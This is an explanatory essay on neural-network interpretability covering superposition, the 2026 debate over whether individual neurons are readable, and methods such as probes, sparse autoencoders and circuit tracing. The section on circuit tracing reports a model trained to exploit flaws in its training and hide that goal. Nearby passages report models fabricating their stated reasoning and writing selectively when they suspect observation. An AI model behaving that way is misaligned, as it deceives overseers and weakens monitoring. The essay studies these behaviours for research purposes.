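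In larger networks, the architecture and ease of learning also affect which computation the network learns. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn substitutes for the intended goal that use simpler features or bring reward more often. In one of their tests, a network trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Following colour had never brought more reward than following shape, so the preference must have come from the network, the training method or the way the images showed the objects.

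In language models, the pretrained weights probably have the most influence on which computation a reward produces. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) cites a finding that even rewards that tend to favour wrong answers can bring out strong reasoning under certain conditions. Most of that reasoning must therefore have come from the pretrained model.

Researchers understand these influences well enough to explain many results afterwards, but they can rarely predict them. Zhong and colleagues located the boundary between the Clock and the Pizza by training many networks, and their explanation of why it lies there is plausible but not derived from theory. Langosco and colleagues leave to future work the question of which stand-ins a network is most likely to learn. They were also somewhat surprised by a maze in which the reward, a piece of cheese, lay in the top right corner during training.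 The network kept heading for that corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large part of the maze, whereas in CoinRun scattering the coin over a fifth of the level had been enough.

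## Why single neurons are hard to read, and the dispute over whether they are

Networks that earn the same score can compute different things, so finding out which computation a network learned requires looking inside it. The neurons are the obvious place to start. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, collects the ones that make a neuron fire most strongly, and looks for what they have in common. If a neuron fires for every dog and nothing else, "dog" is a good label. A full set of such labels would work like the variable names in a handwritten program.

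### Early attempts to label neurons

Some neurons in image networks have simple labels. In 2018 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, tested whether these neurons were also the important ones by deleting neurons, singly and in groups, and measuring how much worse the network performed. According to The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018), deleting neurons that responded to one class of picture, such as cats, made little difference. Someone who studied only the readable neurons could therefore miss much of what the network was doing.

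A well-known example of a hard-to-read neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported that the neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

Neurons in language models looked harder to read. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) scored neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14 for how well a person could interpret them. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as sums of a few features, scored 12.

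In the same year, Cammarata and others at OpenAI tried to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron had fired and wrote a short description. It then used only the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire at each token of other passages. A description scored well if the predictions rose and fell with the real activations. About 1.7% of the neurons passed the project's most generous test, a correlation above 0.7, so their descriptions accounted for at least roughly half the variation in their activations.

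### Five features in two numbers

By then, most researchers explained polysemantic neurons with superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) explains why this would be useful. If each of 1,000 neurons stood for one concept, the network could hold at most 1,000 concepts, and concepts about dogs alone would use up many of those.

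In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied how this could work by training tiny networks to compress several features into fewer numbers and then recover them. With five features and two numbers, each feature can be drawn as an arrow on a flat page. The arrows are spread furthest apart when they point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with 72° between neighbours.

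The network stores a feature by setting its two numbers to the coordinates of that feature's arrow. When only feature i is present, the network reads feature j by multiplying the matching coordinates of the arrows for i and j and adding the products. If both arrows have length 1, the result is the cosine of the angle between them.

$$\text{reading of } j = \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

The stored feature gets a reading of 1. Its two neighbours each get cos 72°, or 0.309, although neither is present, and the two features on the far side each get cos 144°, or -0.809. The network can remove the negative readings by cutting them off at zero, as neurons A and B do in the small network. To remove the neighbours' positive readings too, it can subtract 0.309 from every reading before the cut-off. This leaves only the stored feature, at 0.691, and multiplying by 1.447 brings it back to 1.

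The next table shows what the same procedure recovers when several features are present.

| Features present | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are present together, both come out too strong, but the network still identifies them correctly. When features 1 and 3 are present together, the network misses both and reports feature 2, which isn't there. Half of the ten possible pairs fail in this way. When all five features are present, their arrows cancel and the network detects none of them.

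Superposition therefore helps only when features rarely occur together. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about one input in 1,000, and the pentagon's average squared error is about 0.0013. A network that used its two numbers for two features and guessed the average for the other three would have an error of about 0.030, 23 times as much. If each feature is present half the time, 81% of inputs contain at least two. The pentagon's error is then 1.51, while the network that keeps only two features has an error of 0.75. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in the networks they trained. When features were common, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were rare enough, the networks arranged all five in a pentagon.

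Superposition would make neurons polysemantic. If the first of the two numbers were a neuron's activation, it would be 1 for feature 1, 0.309 for features 2 and 5, and -0.809 for features 3 and 4. Someone labelling this neuron by what makes it fire would list features 1, 2 and 5, which may have nothing in common. The grouping would also be arbitrary, because the network would work equally well if any two features swapped arrows.

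A real network has far more dimensions than a flat page. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically overlap by only about 0.016, so many more than 4,096 features can fit with little confusion as long as few are present at once. If networks store features this way, neurons are the wrong units to study, and researchers first have to find the directions that represent features. Most researchers took this view and turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders.

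### The cat-and-car neuron again

Cammarata, who had moved to Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 15, 2026) that he and most of the field had misread the evidence. He calls the essay informal and its claim a working hypothesis.

His best-known example is the cat-and-car neuron, which he now thinks detects V shapes, like those in a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* lists other pointed things that activate it, such as a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner, and reports that round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

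It's easy to invent a phrase that covers any two things, so we should test whether the phrase predicts anything new. "Cats and cars" gives no reason to expect a response to a pool table, whereas "V shapes" does. "V shapes" also predicts which images won't make the neuron fire. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron fires for foxes but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This is decent evidence for the new label, but it doesn't make the old one false. A revision of the essay on October 30 clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

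Cammarata also withdrew the original example of superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the combination. This was the only such circuit he and Olah published, and he knows of none from anyone else.

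He proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. The neuron's training history shows how one led to the next, but someone who saw it only at the end of training would seem to find a neuron that detects two unrelated things.

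Such links can be hard to see from outside. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's long review of the essay and the reactions to it, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Decoding the addresses revealed more "pr" words. In another case, a neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions because the labelling tool was given only the text before each activation, when often the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat".

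Asking why two things share a neuron is a waste of time under superposition, since almost any other pairing would have worked, but under recursive generalization the pairing is a clue to what the network treats as similar. The two explanations also make different predictions about small networks, which Cammarata tested on InceptionV1.

### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata and his colleagues could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He blames the network's architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow, and the weak tools of the time, which made those layers look even messier. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons in the new version are easy to interpret.

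This result is hard to explain if a shortage of neurons made them respond to unrelated things, because the new network has no more neurons than the old one. Cammarata also trained versions whose sizes ranged over a factor of 300. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack more unrelated things into each neuron, but he found that its neurons covered broader categories instead. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

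When he retrained the original design without the improvements, the deep layers were messy again. He followed the least readable neurons he could find through training and saw them start responding to related things, without sudden jumps to unrelated ones.

The retraining is the strongest part of the essay's case about image networks, because he changed the suspected cause and the problem went away. The measurement is the weak point, because "easily interpretable" is a judgement made by the person who proposed the theory. People also recognise shapes and poses in images at a glance, so success with images doesn't guarantee success with text.

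### What "90% of neuron poles" means

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. Unlike A and B, each neuron in most recent language models computes two weighted sums of its inputs, the gate g and a second sum u, and combines them.

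$$\text{activation} = \text{SiLU}(g) \times u \qquad\qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

SiLU is a smooth version of the cut-off at zero. If g is 4, the activation is 7.86 when u is 2 and -7.86 when u is -2. If g is -4, the gate is nearly closed, and the same two values of u give activations of only -0.14 and 0.14. The neuron can therefore have a strong effect in either direction, and the inputs that drive it strongly positive may differ completely from those that drive it strongly negative. Cammarata counts the positive and negative ends separately.

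So the claim that 90% of poles have one main job is weaker than the claim that 90% of neurons do. A neuron that detects legal language at one end and recipes at the other counts as two poles with one job each, but someone counting whole neurons would call it polysemantic. If the two ends of a neuron were independent, a 90% rate for poles would mean that 81% of neurons had one main job at each end.

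Cammarata warns that the number also depends on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to people associated with him, and the *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to steam engines and other voyages. The number also changes with whether he counts related things, such as similar idioms in two languages, as one job or two. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He says he doesn't think a single score is very important, and that he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

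Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so the 2% to 4% of poles left unexplained still amounts to between 66,000 and 131,000.

News reports often compare the 90% with the 1.7% from 2023, but, as thezvi points out, the two figures are not directly comparable because almost everything about the measurement changed.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
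| Unit | Whole neurons | Poles |
| Test | A description has to predict activations token by token | An audit finds one main job |
| Result | 1.7% | About 90% |

A fairer comparison uses the same model. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error should be no more than about four percentage points either way, so the gap between 1.7% and 70% is too large to be chance. But part of the gap exists because the new estimate uses an easier test. A neuron can have one main meaning even if a short description of it predicts its activations badly.

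### How many neurons a task needs

Even neurons with clear labels would be of little use if every behaviour depended on hundreds of thousands of them. In January, nine months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had measured how many neurons a behaviour depends on, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons, and a simple grammatical task. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder versions put other words between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete".

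The researchers first scored every neuron on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. A neuron's score was the difference in its activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the gradient of the model's preference with respect to that activation. They used backpropagation here to find how the neurons affect an output, not to change the weights. To get cleaner scores from a single backward pass, they treated the curved parts of the calculation as straight lines near each input.

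They then kept the highest-scoring neurons as a circuit and ablated the others by replacing each one's activation with its average. Two measures, calculated on 40 new pairs, show whether the circuit is right. With m for the model's preference for the correct verb in logits, they are

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(\text{all but circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

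where "none" means that every neuron has its average activation. Suppose the full model prefers "are" by 5 logits and the model with no working neurons prefers it by 1. If the circuit alone gives 4.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives 1.2, completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 for completeness.

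About 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in the sentence, brought both measures close to perfect. That is roughly 0.04% of the neurons in the model. The researchers needed about the same number of features when they used sparse autoencoders instead.

Arora and colleagues found that earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because they measured the output of a whole block of neurons, where the contributions of thousands of neurons are already mixed together in the residual stream. Circuits built from those mixed numbers have to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from the activations of individual neurons. A neuron's activation is a more natural unit because the network applies its curved function to each neuron separately, whereas the coordinates of the mixed output have no special status.

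The team also repeated a test from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* in which a model must name the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations.

A small circuit can still be hard to read, and 200 neurons is a lot for a rule that takes one line to state. The sentences also came from templates, and the attention components ran normally throughout. But if the neurons were tangled together, a researcher would expect to need far more of them, so the result removes one of the main reasons for abandoning neurons.

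### Predicting a neuron from its description

On November 10, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion to Cammarata's essay. The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, meaning that only some of its blocks of neurons run for each token. It lists three ways neurons could have turned out to be uninterpretable. A neuron might do nothing identifiable on its own, it might fire strongly on a mixture of inputs that no short description covers, or its description might be too vague to predict anything.

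They began by ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would lower the typical probability of the right token by about 6% of its value. The result means that a neuron matters mostly when it fires strongly, not that 92.2% of neurons are useless, because the ablated activations belong to different neurons on different text. Tigges and colleagues found most of a neuron's influence in the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activation range.

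To find out what a neuron does, the researchers traced which earlier components drove it on a given text and which later ones used its output. They grouped cases that involved similar components and called each group a mode. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, and the rest usually had only a few. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish random text from text that made the neuron fire with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could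 in principle repair.

The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks, because strong activations are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. In 1,000 passages, the judge would usually flag the right one, along with about 50 others. A 95% accurate description is therefore good enough to tell what a neuron is about, but not to predict when it will fire. The writing test is better evidence, because a description that missed what drives the neuron would be unlikely to lead to record-breaking activations. The 73% figure is also more informative. It leaves about a quarter of the repairable damage unexplained, even among the strong activations where descriptions work best.

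### Looking at what a neuron adds

All of these labels are based on the inputs that make a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a November 23 post from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also examined what a neuron contributes to the output. An active neuron adds one fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The researchers translated each list into the words it makes more likely.

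One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model's output toward "John". If the neuron is labelled only by its inputs, this mix of topics looks arbitrary, and an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

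Shone and Dunlap used this approach to answer three standard objections to studying neurons. The first is that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. This mattered less on the output side, where a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The second is that the code for a concept changes from one layer to the next, so labels from one layer don't apply in another. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They partly agree with the third objection, that facts are spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* goes on to use neurons for safety tasks such as detecting harmful text.

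The 1% is a share of cases, not of neurons, and it counts only concepts that a neuron adds at the same moment. The "John" neuron passes this test, yet someone who knew only that it adds "John" would not have guessed that it fires for a password cracker. A complete description of a neuron has to cover both what makes it fire and what it adds.

Clean neurons also don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. The 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B all write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap unless most of them write the same few things. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a well-trained network that is close to full capacity to have compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that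 superposition everywhere would create too much noise, that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved, and that the residual stream needs the space much more. She also notes that when a Goodfire method split a network's weights into parts, the blocks of neurons had fewer active parts than neurons.

If Linsefors is right, Elhage and colleagues' geometry could be correct even though Cammarata is also right about neurons. This is my reading of the evidence, and nobody has yet measured it directly in a large model.

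### From a labelled neuron to a predictable model

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon suggested that people may remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and led the modular-addition study, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

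Part of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that a neuron has a role someone can describe, that researchers understand a circuit, and that they can predict what a whole model will do.

There is good evidence that many neurons have roles a person can put into words. Three teams using different methods found such roles for most of the neurons they examined, at least when the neurons fired strongly. Nanda's objection affects how many neurons qualify more than whether many do. A looser definition gives a higher percentage, and a strict test, such as predicting every activation, would still give one well below 90%.

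Researchers understand far fewer circuits. Arora and colleagues found the neurons behind two narrow tasks they had chosen in advance, subject-verb agreement and a question about state capitals. Labels for individual neurons don't explain how the neurons work together. Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups or the attention components. Nanda gave Hindustan Times a deliberately odd example, in which a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Correct labels for both would not reveal the plan.

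None of these studies shows that researchers can predict a whole model's behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues could label most of the important arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B, but counting the rules that applied to a problem didn't explain the model's mistakes. The researcher Jacob Hilton estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the top models. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because labelling a neuron is only a small part of explaining how the model uses it.

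Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it goes on, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, and because larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels that idea highly speculative. Dean Ball's essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* discusses what would follow if Cammarata is right, but Ball warns that he may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons and wrong about what they imply.

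Prediction matters most for situations that nobody has seen yet. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) writes that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour before it appeared in use. Researchers describe a neuron based on the inputs on which they saw it fire, and Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanations changed with the dataset. A neuron labelled "V shapes" after a million photographs may do something else on an input unlike any of them, just as the CoinRun network's tendency to go right went unnoticed until somebody moved the coin.

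## How researchers look inside, and how much they recover

Labelling neurons one at a time doesn't let anyone predict what a model will do, so researchers also use tools that find information spread over many neurons or trace how parts of a network work together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025), a review by 29 researchers, sets a demanding standard for these tools: a person understands how a network makes decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. The review said the field still needed to make considerable progress before it met most of its goals.

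Researchers can look inside a network in two ways. They can start from a concept, such as "this request is harmful", and look for the part of the network that represents it. Or they can reverse-engineer the network by splitting it into parts, proposing what each part does and testing the proposals. Probes suit the first approach, and most of the other tools suit the second.

### Probes

To build a probe, or simple classifier, for harmful requests, a researcher runs thousands of requests through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and labels each request as harmful or harmless. Supervised learning then finds a weight for each activation. With h for the list of activations, w for the probe's weights and b for a constant,

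$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The product w · h is a weighted sum, like the one that produced the small network's logit. The weights define a direction in the activations, and the probe measures how far the activations point that way. This takes so little computation that a company can do it for every conversation. Booth reports that Anthropic already uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

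Researchers have to test a probe on new data, because it can fit almost any labels on a small set of examples. If a layer has 4,096 activations, a probe can usually fit up to 4,097 examples perfectly even if the labels come from coin flips.

Even when a probe is accurate on new examples, the network may not use the information the probe detects. If neuron B's output weight in the small network were zero, a probe could still read B's activation perfectly, though B would have no effect on the answer. This is why Bush and colleagues also edited the Sokoban network's plans. A probe may also learn the wrong property. If every harmful request in its training set mentions a chemical, it may detect chemicals rather than harm. Sharkey and colleagues list both problems as open. Probes also can't reveal a property that nobody thought to label.

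### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation tests whether a component matters by replacing its activation and measuring the effect on an output such as a logit. On inputs 1 and 2, the small network's logit is 0.4 and B's activation is 0.5. Setting B to zero raises the logit to 0.6, so B was lowering it by 0.2.

The result depends on the replacement value. A component's activation may rarely be zero, so researchers often replace it with its average instead. B's average activation over the two inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) is 0.25. Replacing B with this average on the first input raises the logit only to 0.5. On the second input, B is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing, but replacing it with the average lowers the logit from 0.75 to 0.65.

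In activation patching, the researcher chooses two inputs that differ in one respect and replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from the other. Copying B's activation from the run on (1, 2) into the run on (2, 1) lowers the logit from 0.75 to 0.55. Copying A's lowers it to 0.6, and copying both lowers it to 0.4, the logit of the run on (1, 2). B therefore accounts for 57% of the difference between the runs and A for 43%. In a deeper network, the shares may not add up to 100%, because components affect one another.

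Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used this kind of test in 2022 to find a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers found 26 attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens, that together produce this answer. Some detect the repeated name, some make later heads attend less to it, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all the other attention heads with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

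When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, the preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had been doing little took over the copying. Redundancy also makes it hard to test Llama's arithmetic rules one at a time. Researchers can look for backups by ablating components together, but the number of combinations grows very quickly.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labels, and ablation needs a component to remove. Sparse autoencoders are meant to supply the components when nobody knows in advance what to look for. The researcher collects activations from one layer on a huge amount of text and trains a second network to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few features. With x for the activations, the two steps are

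$$f_i = \max(0,\ e_i \cdot x + b_i) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The first step computes how strongly each feature i is present. The second multiplies that strength by the feature's direction d_i and adds up the results, along with a constant c, to give the reconstruction x̂. There are usually many more features than activations, but only a few are active at once. Training adjusts e, b, d and c to lower

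$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Each direction has length 1, so training can't lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

This objective does not require the features to mean anything to a person. After training, a person or another model examines the text on which each feature is active and proposes a label. One way to check the label is to change the feature and see whether the model's output changes as expected from the label. Anthropic researchers did this in 2024 with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they boosted it, Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's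 Inner Mysteries*.

Another check is to put the reconstruction back into the model in place of the original activations. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a 16-million-feature autoencoder trained on GPT-4's activations. GPT-4's loss rose to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation, so the reconstruction had lost a good deal of what made GPT-4 better than such a model.

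The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If a feature's true strength is 1 and no other feature is present, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder's estimate, f, is 1 - λ/2, which is 0.9 when λ is 0.2. Later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Another distortion can make a label unreliable. Suppose a model represents a lion by adding an "animal" direction and a "lion" direction, which are at right angles and each have length 1. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ on text about lions. If its "lion" feature instead combines both directions, that feature alone can reconstruct the activations just as well with a strength of 1.41, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The "animal" feature then stays at zero for lions but still activates for other animals, so a monitor that relied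 on its label would miss every lion. David Chanin and colleagues found gaps like this in real autoencoders and call the effect absorption.

The features also depend on the training run. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B with different random starting weights, and found that only about 30% of the features were shared. This makes it hard to treat the features as a list of the concepts in the network.

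In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that autoencoders didn't help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests that weren't in its training examples. Probes that used a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also did worse than those on the raw activations, so the autoencoder had discarded useful information. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

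DeepMind's test had labelled examples, which suits probes. Autoencoders could still help a researcher who doesn't know what to look for, but that researcher would need another way to check the findings. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that also needs no labelled explanations but describes activations in ordinary language.

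### Tracing a circuit through a replacement model

Sparse autoencoders describe the activations at one point in a network, but not how one set of activations leads to the next. Circuit tracing, the method behind the account of 36 + 59, is an attempt to explain those steps. Anthropic's researchers replaced the network's blocks of neurons with a trained substitute that uses sparse features to reproduce the blocks' outputs. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one.

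The researcher supplies a prompt and an output token to explain. The original model runs on the prompt, and the program records which earlier tokens its attention heads drew on and the scaling that keeps the activations in range. The replacement model uses these recorded values unchanged. The program then adds an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original neurons' output, so the final result exactly matches the original model's on this one prompt.

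With attention and scaling fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product. For a source feature s and a later feature t,

$$\text{influence}(s \to t) = a_s \times w_{s \to t}$$

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} is the combined weight of all the direct routes from s to t. If a feature has an activation of 2 and a combined weight of 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the later feature's input. The program calculates these influences for every pair, removes the weak ones and produces a graph that runs from the prompt to the output. The researcher groups related features and labels the groups.

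Researchers check the graph by changing a group of features in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When Claude had to continue the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the graph contained features for the rhyme "rabbit" before the model had started the second line. TIME reports that the researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The change in the whole line is good evidence that the model used the planned word to construct it.

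The error terms make each graph match the model's output, but they are themselves unexplained. The attention patterns are copied from the original run, so a graph also can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, which can be the main thing a researcher wants to know. Without error terms or recorded attention, Anthropic's largest replacement for an 18-layer research model picked the same next token as the original about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying accounts for about a quarter of their prompts, and even those covered only part of the computation. Anthropic estimated that a person needed several hours to analyze a prompt of a few dozen words.

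Circuit tracing can test whether a model's written account of its reasoning matches its computation. Lindsey and colleagues found cases where the model performed the steps it described, cases where it made them up, and cases where it worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested. They also examined a version of the model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its own training process and to hide that it was doing so. It avoided revealing this goal when asked, but Lindsey and colleagues found related features in its representation of its "Assistant" character. A model's written reasoning is therefore an incomplete guide to its computation. Booth also reports that models can be selective about what they write when they suspect that someone is watching.

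### Several circuits can pass the same test

A researcher can find a circuit that reproduces a behaviour and still be wrong to call it the explanation. Suppose either of two components, P and Q, is enough to produce the right answer. A circuit with only one of them reproduces the behaviour, and ablating only one from the full model doesn't change the answer. A researcher who finds P first could fully and accurately describe how P produces the answer without discovering Q or learning which of the two the model depends on more.

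Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how often more than one explanation fits the same network. They trained networks on simple logical functions such as exclusive-or, keeping them small enough to check every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. They also tried starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for activations that carry it out, but several algorithms could fit the same network, and one algorithm could fit several parts of it.

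Larger networks do more tasks at once, which might rule out some of these alternatives, but nobody can check such networks exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If the aim is to predict or control behaviour, two explanations that make the same correct predictions may be equally useful. Uniqueness matters more on unfamiliar inputs, where P and Q may disagree.

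Finding circuits is also computationally hard. A network with 30 components has more than a billion possible subsets to search, and the number for the 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B has about 138,000 digits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025), proves that for many versions of the problem, including finding the smallest circuit that preserves an output, no efficient method can work for every network unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Some versions stay hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

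Other versions of the problem are easy. An efficient method can always find a circuit that preserves an output and has at least one component it needs, though many of the others may be unnecessary. The proofs also concern the hardest possible networks, and trained networks may be much easier. Arora and colleagues found their small circuit for subject-verb agreement by ranking neurons with gradients, which takes little computation. Such shortcuts often work, but they don't guarantee that the circuit is the smallest or the only one.

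### Training a network to have small circuits

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid some of these difficulties by changing how they trained the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small transformers on Python code and kept most of the weights at zero by setting all but the largest to zero after each update. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't spread a calculation over thousands of others, so a researcher has fewer connections to trace.

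For simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, they then removed components until only those needed for good performance were left. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. The quotation-mark circuit is almost as easy to follow as a few lines of code. One neuron was active at any opening mark, and another distinguished single marks from double ones. A later attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

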